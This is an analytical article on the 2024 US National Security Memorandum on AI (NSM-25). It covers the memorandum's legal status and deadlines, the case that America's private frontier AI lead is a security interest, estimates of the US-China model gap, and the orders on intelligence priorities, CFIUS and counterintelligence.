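# The US frontier AI industry as a national security asset in the 2024 National Security Memorandum

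## What the 2024 memorandum was and what it ordered

National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25, was an order on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It told the defence and intelligence agencies how to use AI, and a wider set of agencies how to help and protect the private American companies that build it. The second task rested on the premise that the lead of America's private AI industry is a national security interest, which the government must protect and extend even though it owns none of the companies. The order remained in force for a little over nineteen months. It did not settle what the government owes these companies, or may demand of them, once it counts their work as part of national security.

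The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) runs to nearly 40 pages and names no company or rival country. Biden had required such a document a year earlier in section 4.8 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a broad order on the safe development of AI. He declared that requirement met in the memorandum's opening lines.

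### A presidential order to agencies

Presidents use written national security directives to inform department heads of their decisions and, usually, to require them to act (Galvin, *Overlooked Orders*, 2024). Each administration names its own series. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives and Donald Trump issued National Security Presidential Memoranda (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Directives*, 2019). Joe Biden issued National Security Memoranda.

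The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) advised that a directive, whatever its label, has the same legal effect as an executive order, because the substance of the president's decision matters and the form of the document does not. The two differ mainly in publication. In the Federation of American Scientists' *What's the Difference Between an Executive Order and a Directive?* (2013), Harold Relyea, a longtime specialist at the Congressional Research Service, noted that an executive order must in almost all cases appear in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, to have legal effect. Many national security directives stay classified for years or decades.

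Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of its mandatory provisions apply to parts of the government. The White House asked AI companies to cooperate voluntarily, for example in the testing of new models before release, so a company could ignore the memorandum without breaking the law.

The memorandum was addressed to agencies, but it could still affect AI laboratories because agencies administer laws that bind companies. The clearest example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Biden told the committee to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to proprietary knowledge of how to build powerful AI. A laboratory seeking foreign investment could therefore have its deal reviewed for that risk.

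Under section 8, the memorandum creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so a developer robbed by foreign spies could not sue the government for failing to provide the promised protection. Section 8 also makes every order subject to existing law and to the money that Congress appropriates. The second condition mattered most for power plants and data centres, where Biden instructed his chief of staff's office to "coordinate" efforts to speed up permits. In *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, read that verb as a tacit admission that Congress and the state and local governments hold much of the authority over these projects.

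Presidents had used such directives to influence private industry before. Galvin cites one from May 1986 in which Ronald Reagan ordered the Departments of Defense and Commerce to encourage American machine-tool makers to improve their production base. Trump signed a national security directive in February 2019 that, according to Galvin, led to an action plan for protecting the American advantage in AI. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) calls NSM-25 the first-ever National Security Memorandum on AI, which is true only within Biden's series of directives.

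Galvin thinks a president has fairly firm legal footing when a security directive is really about a domestic industry, and firmer footing than for an ordinary directive, because courts rarely second-guess a president who invokes national security. Much of that deference rests on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 Supreme Court decision about foreign relations, but the Court has never settled whether the same latitude covers security matters with no foreign side. Galvin expects judges to avoid deciding that question. NSM-25 would probably have been an easy case anyway, because its orders on spying, visas and foreign investment all concern dealings with other countries, and its economic orders mostly asked officials to study things.

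### Three objectives, and how section 3 is built

Biden set three objectives in section 2. The United States must lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The government must use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards. It must also keep building an international framework for governing AI. Sections 3, 4 and 5 cover these objectives in order. Section 6 covers coordination and reporting, section 7 contains definitions, and section 8 sets out the legal limits. On the same day, the White House published a companion framework with rules for the agencies' own use of AI.

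The premise does its work in section 3, which has three parts.

Section 3.1 is about innovation and competition. The White House treated skilled people and computing power as the main drivers of AI progress, and most of the section's orders concern one or the other. Biden directed three departments to use every legal means to bring foreign experts into the country, and he commissioned one study of the market for AI talent and another of the industry's competitive position. The Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies had to consider large-scale AI when planning their own computing facilities. The National Science Foundation had to share computing resources with universities, nonprofits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack them. Several agencies were also to use their existing powers to make public investments in strategic AI technologies, and to assess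 whether they needed new powers to do so.

Section 3.2 covers foreign intelligence threats. The White House judged that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security purposes. It listed research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that competitors had used. It added "gray-zone" methods, such as laws that make a company hand over technology or keep its data inside a country as a condition of doing business there. Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2024), in *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, describe these as tactics that trigger no clear legal response. The White House ordered officials to review the government's intelligence priorities, find the weak points in the AI supply chain, and screen foreign investments for access to AI secrets. It also promised companies,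 universities and other private bodies "appropriate Government assistance", though only "as necessary", and did not specify what form the help would take.

Section 3.3, on safety testing, is by far the longest. It made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main government contact for AI companies on voluntary testing of their models.

The phrase "strategic national asset" does not appear in the memorandum, although commentators sometimes apply it to the industry to sum up this approach. The White House referred five times to the "United States AI ecosystem" and used "assets" only for things like power lines and data. It never defined the ecosystem, but the term plainly covers more than a few large companies, since section 3.2 also protects the intellectual property of universities and civil society. The choice of word has some bearing on what the government may demand, because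 an asset is commonly understood to have an owner who can direct its use, and the memorandum contains no claim of ownership or command over private developers.

The memorandum has a classified annex that covers further sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The annex evidently contains orders as well as analysis, because section 6 requires agencies to report on their "taskings" in it along with the rest. A gap in the public text therefore does not mean that Biden gave no order on the point. This is especially true of spying, where a government is most likely to keep its instructions secret. Compliance is also hard to check, since the agencies' main progress reports went to the president. Parrish and colleagues report that the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the lack of transparency and complained that the security agencies were left to police themselves.

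### The terms it defines

A "frontier AI model" is, in the White House's definition, "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". The yardsticks are widely accepted public benchmarks, or similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capability. CSIS gives as examples the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and observes that the memorandum mostly passes over the narrower systems of 2012 to 2022, such as face recognition. (The companies that develop frontier models are the "frontier laboratories" of later sections.)

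The definition is relative and sets no threshold of size or cost, so a model can drop out of the category merely because its rivals improve. Executive Order 14110, from which NSM-25 borrows most of its vocabulary, has a different category, the "dual-use foundation model". A model in that category must have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform at a high level, or be easily made to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as designing biological weapons.

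Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. The executive order defines a weight as a numerical parameter within a model that helps determine its outputs in response to inputs. Training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing, but the finished weights are data, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

The gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of copying it is the idea behind "critical technical artifacts", a term the White House introduced in NSM-25. It means information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, attaining or using the model's capabilities if someone other than the developer had it. Under present methods, the weights always qualify, and training data and code do in some cases. NSM-25 adds that future ways of building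 AI may depend on different artifacts.

The definition covers things specific to one model, so a training method that works for any model fits it poorly. This is presumably why Biden, in his instruction to CFIUS, listed training techniques, algorithmic improvements and hardware advances in addition to the artifacts. A thief who learns the methods may be able to build the next model, rather than getting only the one finished model that stolen weights provide.

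### The timetable

Most of the orders had deadlines, counted in days from the signing. The table lists the orders that concern spying, talent and economic competitiveness, along with the general duty to report.

| Section | Order | Responsible office | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2(b)(i) | Review intelligence priorities for threats to American AI | National Security Council staff; Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 90 days | 22 January 2025 |
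| 3.1(c)(iv) | Convene agencies on faster visa processing | National security adviser | 90 days | 22 January 2025 |
| 6(b)(iii) | Set up a committee on hiring AI talent into government | AI National Security Coordination Group | 90 days | 22 January 2025 |
| 3.1(c)(ii) | Analyse the AI talent market at home and abroad | Chair of the Council of Economic Advisers | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
| 3.1(c)(iii) | Assess the private AI sector's competitive advantage | Director of the National Economic Council | 180 days | 22 April 2025 |
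| 3.2(b)(ii) | Identify critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors could disrupt them | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 180 days, then ongoing | 22 April 2025 |
| 6(b)(i) | Report to the president on all taskings | Heads of seven departments and agencies | 270 days, then yearly | 21 July 2025 |
| 3.1(c)(i) | Use all legal authorities to attract foreign experts | Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security | Ongoing | None |
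| 3.2(d)(i) | Weigh foreign access to AI secrets in investment reviews | CFIUS | None | None |

Biden left office on 20 January 2025. Only two dated orders in the public text fell due before then, and both set up working groups: one on buying AI, due on 23 November 2024, and the coordination group of chief AI officers, due on 8 December. The 90-day deadlines came two days after he left. CSIS had warned before the election that, whoever won, a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines. It also suggested that Trump might cancel only particular provisions.

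By the Justice Department's reasoning, a directive stays in force after a change of president until a president takes further action on it, so Trump's agencies worked under Biden's instructions, at least on paper, for more than sixteen months. The longest deadline, 540 days for guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research, expired on 17 April 2026. Seven weeks later, on 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in section 3(f) of its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

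## The argument that a private industry's lead is a national security interest

The White House scattered its case for the premise over the first three sections of NSM-25. Put in order, the White House's reasoning has six steps:

1. AI already matters to national security. It will probably matter more, because the forces behind its recent progress show little sign of weakening (sections 1(c) and 1(e)).
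2. The recent advances came mostly from outside government, and private companies hold much of the computing power and expertise behind them (section 1(d)).
3. The United States has a head start, and no other country's AI industry matches its own (sections 2(a) and 3.1(a)).
4. Competitors are working hard to catch up. They may soon spend more on research than American developers can match without government support (section 3.1(a)).
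5. Losing the technological edge would greatly harm American security. It would also damage American foreign policy and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms around the world (section 1(f)).
6. The government must therefore strengthen the industry and protect it from foreign spies (sections 2(a), 3(a) and 3.1(a)).

Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims, although two of them rest partly on forecasts that AI will keep improving and that rivals may outspend American companies. Step 5 combines a prediction that a rival's lead would weaken American forces with a value judgement that American pre-eminence is good for the rest of the world. That judgement is about whose power is preferable, so someone could accept every fact on the list and still reject it. Step 6 is a claim about what the government ought to do. It assumes that government help would work and would be worth the cost, neither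 of which the White House stated.

A company can also have the best model without making the country safer. In section 3(a), the White House gave three reasons why leadership in AI would make it safer: leadership makes military and intelligence applications possible, brings economic growth, and helps the country avoid strategic surprise. Only the last clearly depends on being first, since an army can use the second-best model and an economy can grow with it.

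Even the claim that frontier models matter to security was partly speculative in 2024. Sam Bresnick, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted in commenting on NSM-25 that the White House had not specified any military applications that the most advanced models would make possible. He wrote that their uses in military logistics and decision-making were still largely unproven, and that the memorandum did not address the smaller models that run on drones.

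### How officials put it

Jake Sullivan (2024), Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University in Washington on the day it was signed. He said that the big technology companies, "by virtue of being American", had given the country a national security lead that the government wanted to extend. But he warned that the lead was "not guaranteed", and he worried most about slow deployment, because rivals with worse models could still gain the advantage by putting them to use faster. He also expressed less certainty about where AI was heading than the memorandum does. Some experts had told him that progress would speed up and others that it would soon level off, so policy had to suit both cases.

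Sullivan said the government also had a second duty, which was to ensure fair competition and open markets, protect civil liberties and make sure that advanced AI was safe. He described the two duties as being in "healthy tension" and did not say which should take priority when they conflict.

In a statement the White House published the same day, Lael Brainard, who directed the National Economic Council, explained why such rich companies might need help. She called leadership in the most advanced models "vital for our national security in coming years" and attributed the American lead to the private sector, talent, chip design, capital markets and abundant computing power. She warned that earlier technologies, invented and commercialised in the United States, had moved offshore because the public sector did too little to support them. Brainard gave no example, but chip manufacturing is the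 obvious one. The comparison fits data centres better than laboratories, because a data centre, like a chip factory, can be built wherever land and power are cheap.

At an event on 9 December 2024, Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, contrasted frontier AI with earlier technologies (transcript in CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). The Department of Defense, with some help from the intelligence agencies, had paid for the development of nuclear weapons, space technology, radar, long-range missiles and the early internet. This gave officials a close understanding of each technology and the power to shape it. They had much less of both with frontier AI. "We have very little control over what companies put out", Buchanan said.

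Buchanan did not think this was a bad thing. His interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon planned to spend $300 billion on AI data centres and energy in 2025, almost half the defence budget. Buchanan asked Allen whether he was glad that the government was not paying for it. He answered the complaint that the memorandum favoured speed over safety by saying that trains ran faster once railway companies and the government had agreed on safety standards.

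Buchanan slightly overstated the novelty when he called AI the first revolutionary technology that the Department of Defense had not funded. Sullivan's list of past technological leaps began with electrification, which was not funded by a defence budget, and Buchanan himself acknowledged that the department had funded AI research from the 1960s to the 1980s. His contrast does hold for the current generation of models, and in NSM-25 officials offered to protect work that the government had mostly not funded. This affects what the government may demand of the laboratories, because in Buchanan's account officials gained their influence over earlier technologies by funding them.

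### Whether adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments focus too much on which country invents a technology and too little on which country adopts it widely. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) distinguishes a country's capacity to invent from its capacity to spread an invention through its economy, which he calls diffusion. AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving and has many uses, but its benefits come only as the industries that adopt it change how they work. Ding argues that the United States did not dominate the most important inventions in electricity and chemicals between 1870 and 1914, but outgrew Britain and Germany because manufacturers in almost every branch of industry adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding (2023) had testified to the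 Senate that measures of diffusion can predict a country's long-term growth better than measures of innovation.

If Ding is right, the White House was protecting a lead in invention, which matters less than a lead in adoption. But his evidence was reassuring for the United States, because China was further behind in adoption than in invention. In 2018 over 85% of American firms had adopted cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate, and China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States.

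Later figures are mixed. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4% in China. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, those shares still amount to about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Their goal is close to the contest Ding describes.

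Domestic adoption of AI does not require the best models to be American either. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that American and Chinese developers took up Chinese open models at similar rates just after release, although growth levelled off sooner among Americans.

Paul Scharre made a military version of the objection in *Noteworthy* (2024), a copy of the memorandum annotated by researchers at the Center for a New American Security. He argued that if American laboratories are 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but the Pentagon is 5 to 10 years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the lead "doesn't amount to much". His warning is right, but the military balance depends on how the Pentagon's delay compares with the Chinese army's, and he gives no figure for the Chinese delay.

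The administration largely accepted the point about adoption. The second objective of NSM-25 is the government's own use of AI, and Sullivan said in his speech that the country could have the best team and lose because it never put it on the field. A better defence of the premise is that Ding's cases concern economic growth over decades, while the White House also feared surprise, such as a rival acquiring a new cyberattack capability before anyone in the United States knew it was possible. Wide use of last year's models in American factories would not help much against that. Ding's argument therefore shows that a lead at the frontier is not enough and probably matters less for prosperity than officials assumed, but it does not show that the lead is worthless for security.

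### Whether the lead lasts long enough to protect

A lead that disappears within months may not be worth a national policy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) attacks what he calls the "durable lead assumption", the idea that a burst of speed now can create a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, criticizes governments that drop safety rules to win a race. NSM-25 did not do that, but the premise that a private industry's lead is a national security interest does require the lead to last for some time.

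Estimates of the gap are given in percentages or months. Abiri takes his percentages from Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, and Caixin Global (2026) reports the figure from the next edition. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays estimates from Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives a lower one. The two main sources for estimates in months are Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests Chinese models itself.

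| Source | Comparison | Date | How far China trailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abiri, from Stanford | Top models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers | January 2024 | 9.3% |
| Abiri, from Stanford | The same | February 2025 | 1.7% |
| Caixin Global, from Stanford | Top models | 2026 edition | 2.7% |
| ChinaTechNews, from Bloomberg Intelligence | Model performance | May 2026 | 9% |
| ChinaTechNews, from Bloomberg Intelligence | The same | June 2026 | 6% |
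| China Daily | Top models | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |

The gap between US and Chinese models is easier to interpret in months than in percentages, which make the race look closer. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 on Epoch's index, and V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored just under 145, a difference of about 5%. V3.2 scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the 5% difference amounted to more than seven months of progress.

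The gap in months shows no clear trend. Epoch also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese delay may be shorter than CAISI's test of one model suggests. Press reports from late 2026 differ on the size of the gap. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who called it "narrow and fragile". In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible delay at up to nine months and reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) were putting pressure on Chinese laboratories.

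The gap is far wider in computing power and money. Abiri cites estimates that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing capacity, and that it drew $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. Caixin Global reports a figure of $285.9 billion for American private investment from the 2026 edition of the index. These numbers are evidence against the White House's fear that rivals might soon outspend American developers. They exclude Chinese state spending, which is presumably what officials had in mind, but the Chinese state would have to spend a lot to make up for a gap of nearly twelve to one in private investment.

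Abiri considers the narrow gap in models more significant because the gap in resources is so wide, with ten times the computing producing only a short lead. He points to several ways capability spreads. The price of running a model of a given quality fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. About two-thirds of the foundation models released in 2023 were open source. Researchers who change jobs take with them general know-how that trade secret law does not cover. Export controls pushed Chinese companies to stockpile chips, rent computing through the cloud and design more efficient models.

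Any one model's lead is short, but the premise concerns the industry's position, and American companies have renewed their lead each time. According to Epoch, every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States. Abiri allows that even a temporary lead might justify sacrifices if it brought something decisive, such as secure infrastructure or control over standards. If a new model can find weaknesses in software, a seven-month lead gives defenders time to repair many of them before a rival has an equally capable model.

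Because the lead is short, model weights stolen today would be unremarkable within a year or so, which strengthens the case for guarding training methods as well. Counterintelligence cannot stop knowledge from spreading through published research and falling costs.

### Whether the companies' interests are the nation's

Sullivan's phrase "by virtue of being American" implies that a company's nationality makes its success the country's success. Vivek Chilukuri, another of the CNAS annotators, pointed out that the frontier laboratories are very unlike traditional defence contractors, whose ultimate customer is the government. The laboratories govern themselves and sell mostly to other private companies and to foreign governments.

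A company's interests can differ from the country's when it chooses where to build data centres. Janet Egan, also at CNAS, wrote that slow permits and scarce power at home had already encouraged American companies to invest in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which offered cheap energy, sovereign wealth and few regulatory barriers. More of the advanced models might then be trained abroad. A company could benefit from this even if the United States had less control over the technology as a result.

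Buchanan answered that American companies "are global businesses" with good reasons to put some data centres overseas. He thought the government could allow that and still prevent the Chinese military from getting large numbers of chips. Sullivan went further and treated foreign sales as a national gain, because American companies were competing directly with Huawei to supply other countries. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS warned that recent limits on chip exports had led several countries to seek "sovereign AI" to depend less on American technology.

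These replies deal fairly well with where companies build and who they sell to, but they do not help when a company and the government disagree about what a model may be used for. NSM-25 gave officials no new power to settle such a dispute. Chilukuri wanted the federal government and the laboratories to govern the technology jointly, while others have called for state ownership or a state-led project.

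### Whether security talk protects the incumbents

Companies have a motive to describe their success as a matter of national survival. Abiri quotes OpenAI's advice to the White House in March 2025, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told officials in the same consultation that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it did not become law. Abiri thinks such arguments persist because they suit companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

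The argument's convenience for OpenAI explains its popularity but doesn't make it false. The more serious worry is that officials who count scale as a national strength have a reason to go easy on the largest companies when competition law or safety is at issue. In NSM-25, the White House suggested that its economic assessment look at platforms or institutions with "the requisite scale of capital and data resources" for frontier models.

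The White House did provide some protection against this. The word "competition" appears in the title of section 3.1 and in its statement of policy. The order to share computing resources with universities and independent researchers helps smaller players, though Kyle Miller of CSET said it was unclear whether the National AI Research Resource, the programme behind the order, would receive any new computing power. In section 4.1, Biden also asked for simpler procurement so that companies without experienced contracting teams could bid for defence and intelligence work. These measures are small compared with the $300 billion that Allen cited, but they run against the incumbents' interest.

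Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. If China's strength comes from having so many developers, a policy that shielded three American companies from new competitors would weaken the lead it was meant to protect.

The safeguards were weaker when it came to scrutiny of the laboratories. Biden kept safety testing despite the race with China, but he left it voluntary, and Buchanan stressed that the AI Safety Institute was "totally non-regulatory". Biden also did not make the government's help conditional on taking part, so under NSM-25 a laboratory could accept warnings about foreign spies and still refuse to let the institute test its models.

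## The order to raise foreign spying on AI firms among intelligence priorities

NSM-25 relied on the intelligence agencies for much of the protection it offered the laboratories, so Biden's first order in section 3.2 dealt with those agencies' priorities.

### How the ranking works

American intelligence agencies don't have enough people and equipment to watch everything, so the president ranks their subjects. The most important are listed in the President's Intelligence Priorities. Biden (2022), in *National Security Memorandum on the President's Intelligence Priorities*, called the list the president's primary means of telling the agencies which topics matter most, and said it should inform their budgets and staffing. A committee of deputies from the main security departments revises it at least every two years, and the president approves it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence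 (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, then manages a more detailed ranking, the National Intelligence Priorities Framework.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* calls the framework "perhaps the single most important administrative tool" for managing American intelligence. ODNI's January 2021 directive, *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, sets out its working rules. A senior expert on each topic recommends its rank, and the president and the national security adviser decide the top tier. Only the director of national intelligence may change a ranking, whether on their instructions, after a routine review or to meet an emergency. The agencies label their collection requests and research programmes with the framework's codes, and the director reports to the president every year on how well their work matches the ranking.

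A higher rank matters most when two requests compete for the same resource. Suppose two offices want the same team of linguists at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. One wants the team to follow a foreign spy service interested in AI laboratories, and the other wants it to follow a trade ministry. If spying on AI laboratories ranks higher, the first office has the better claim. Over a longer period, the ranking also affects hiring and how the intelligence budget is divided. Unless the budget grows, a topic that moves up takes resources from others. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the main intelligence programme in fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

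An intelligence priority's rank only affects what agencies try to find out. It gives them no new legal powers and doesn't oblige them to tell a company what they learn. An agency that discovered a plot against a laboratory could report it only to the White House and still comply with the framework.

### The orders in section 3.2

In section 3.2(b)(i), Biden gave the National Security Council staff and ODNI 90 days to review both sets of priorities and recommend changes that would help the agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to American AI and closely related industries, such as chip design and production. The order required only the review and recommendations. Moving the subject into the top tier would have taken a further decision by the president or the national security adviser. By the deadline of 22 January 2025, Donald Trump and his appointee held those offices.

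In *The National Security Memo on AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw (2025) expected Biden's staff to finish their recommendations before the inauguration. He thought the recommendations could also help the new administration choose targets for export controls, tariffs and limits on American investment abroad.

Section 3.2(b)(ii) gave ODNI 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. Five departments were to help. The White House did not define the term, but it most obviously means a point whose failure would delay much of the industry, such as a plant that packages a large share of the world's AI chips. This order went further than the review of priorities because Biden also told the agencies to keep taking all appropriate and lawful steps to reduce the risks they found. Shaw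 expected the work to help the United States and its allies exploit their own advantages in the supply chain. The order is defensive, but a list of chokepoints would be just as useful for restricting another country's supply.

The instruction to CFIUS, in section 3.2(d)(i), builds on Executive Order 14083 of September 2022, in which Biden told the committee which kinds of security risk to consider. NSM-25 added foreign access to AI secrets, such as training techniques and critical technical artifacts. If a foreign state's investment fund wanted a minority stake in a laboratory, with a seat on the board, the committee would have to consider what a board member could learn about how the laboratory trains its models, as well as the size of the stake. Intelligence agencies give the committee an analysis of the threat an investor poses, so better collection on foreign interest in AI should also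 improve its reviews.

Shaw expected more scrutiny of AI investments and more blocked deals. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, overstated the effect of Biden's order when it described the instruction as a regulatory mechanism for banning harmful transactions. CFIUS could already impose conditions on a deal, and the president could already prohibit one. The order added a factor for them to weigh, "as appropriate", and only in transactions that CFIUS has the power to review. CFIUS can't review a foreign company's hiring of an engineer away from a laboratory, because the company has made no investment.

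The promise to help companies was weaker than any of these orders, because section 3.2(a) states it as policy without naming a responsible agency or setting a deadline. The closest thing to an order is in section 3.3, on safety, where Biden told the Defense Department, the NSA, the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to publish unclassified guidance on known threats to AI systems "where appropriate". General guidance may help a laboratory set up its defences, but the laboratory will not learn from it that a particular spy service has targeted one of its staff.

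### What the White House said it had ordered

The White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), describes much stronger measures than the memorandum's public text. It says NSM-25 "makes" collection on competitors' operations against the American AI sector "a top-tier intelligence priority", but the public text provides only for a review. The fact sheet also says the memorandum "directs" agencies to give developers the timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence (work to detect and stop foreign spying) information they need to keep their inventions secure. The public text states only a general policy of assistance.

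Officials used the same wording when they briefed reporters, according to The Record's *White House unveils plan for US government to keep its edge*. Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) then reported both claims as provisions of the memorandum. A reader of this coverage would have thought that the ranking had already changed and that warnings to companies were now compulsory.

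The classified annex could account for the difference. The president has the authority to put a subject in the top tier, and an annex would be a natural place to do it, because foreign governments could learn from the ranking what the United States most wants to know. In its directive, ODNI tells officials to consider the risk of exposing the priorities, and provides for a version of them to be shared with only four close allies. Biden may therefore have raised the subject's rank in secret and ordered the public review to work out the details. The annex could also name the agencies that had to warn developers.

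Any increase may also have been temporary. Under Biden's 2022 rules, the director of national intelligence, after consulting the national security adviser, could raise any topic in the framework to "Priority 1" in response to an emerging threat, for up to 180 days at a time. An increase made on the day Biden signed NSM-25 would have expired on 22 April 2025 unless the new director renewed it.

The third explanation is that the fact sheet presented the result officials hoped to get from the review as already achieved. The public record doesn't rule this out. The annex explanation is more charitable and is plausible, but it is a guess, and a laboratory could not have relied on it when deciding how much to spend on its own security.

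### One warning, followed through

Suppose the NSA intercepts a foreign intelligence service's messages about an engineer at an American laboratory. The service plans to offer the engineer consulting work through a research institute it secretly controls, then ask for details of how the laboratory trains its models.

The NSA classifies its report because it would reveal whose messages the agency can read. If the engineer is an American citizen or permanent resident, the NSA normally leaves out the name. An official at another agency who needs the name has to request it under a separate procedure, which the Senate Intelligence Committee wants to write into law.

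The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States, so it would normally approach the laboratory. Biden did not tell it to do so in the public text of NSM-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a 2015 directive on the "duty to warn", but that duty covers threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone, not the theft of trade secrets. If the NSA has kept control over who else receives its report, the FBI needs the NSA's permission to pass the information on.

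The laboratory's head of security can see the report only with a security clearance and an official need to know its contents. If nobody suitable at the laboratory has a clearance, the agencies can grant someone a one-time "read-in" to the secret. They can also write a "tearline", a version that leaves out the source and has a lower classification or none. An unclassified version might say only that a foreign service is offering consulting work to people who work on model training. The company could then warn its whole staff, but it would not know which engineer the service had chosen or whether that engineer had already accepted.

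The FBI might also delay warning the laboratory. If its agents are watching the approach to learn who runs the fake institute, a warning could end the investigation. The government's interest in catching a spy network would then conflict with the company's interest in keeping its secrets, and NSM-25 does not specify which should come first.

NSM-25 does not require the laboratory to do anything after a warning. The laboratory can decline the briefing, leave the engineer's access unchanged and never tell the FBI what happened next. A laboratory that does classified work for the government has some reporting duties, but these come from the rules for cleared contractors, not from NSM-25.

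The laboratory may well be the first to notice something. It is just as free to keep quiet then, and it faces a legal problem if it wants to warn a competitor. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), current law protects companies that share information about cyber threats but gives no equivalent protection for threats specific to AI, such as distillation. This uncertainty discourages developers from working together on assessments, testing and safeguards. Schiff's bill is meant to remove that obstacle.

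### What is known of 2025 and 2026

The government has not published the review of priorities, the list of critical nodes or any account of what agencies did about them. It has not said whether foreign spying on AI companies reached the top tier, or stayed there. CFIUS keeps its individual cases confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often the AI question affected a decision. Public sources therefore do not show whether anyone carried out the orders in section 3.2.

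The bodies that would have done this work were shrinking in 2025. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of ODNI, combines reports from across the government to reveal wider espionage campaigns, such as Chinese efforts to recruit scientists and technical workers. Defense One's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) reported in September that a reorganisation had reduced the center's leadership from six senior directors and assistant directors to one acting director, and that officials expected further cuts. ODNI had also decided to close the centre that combined the agencies' intelligence on cyber threats. One former official told Defense One that an acquaintance had contacted the FBI about a counterintelligence investigation and heard that the whole office was out patrolling the streets of Washington.

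Defense One relied mostly on unnamed former officials, who may have been hostile to the changes, and ODNI did not reply to its questions. ODNI later said that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, had ordered the counterintelligence centre to "proactively combat" foreign intelligence services that plan cyberattacks on American interests (ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*). Some of the cuts may have removed duplication, but a centre with one acting leader probably could not have taken on a new industry as well as its existing work.

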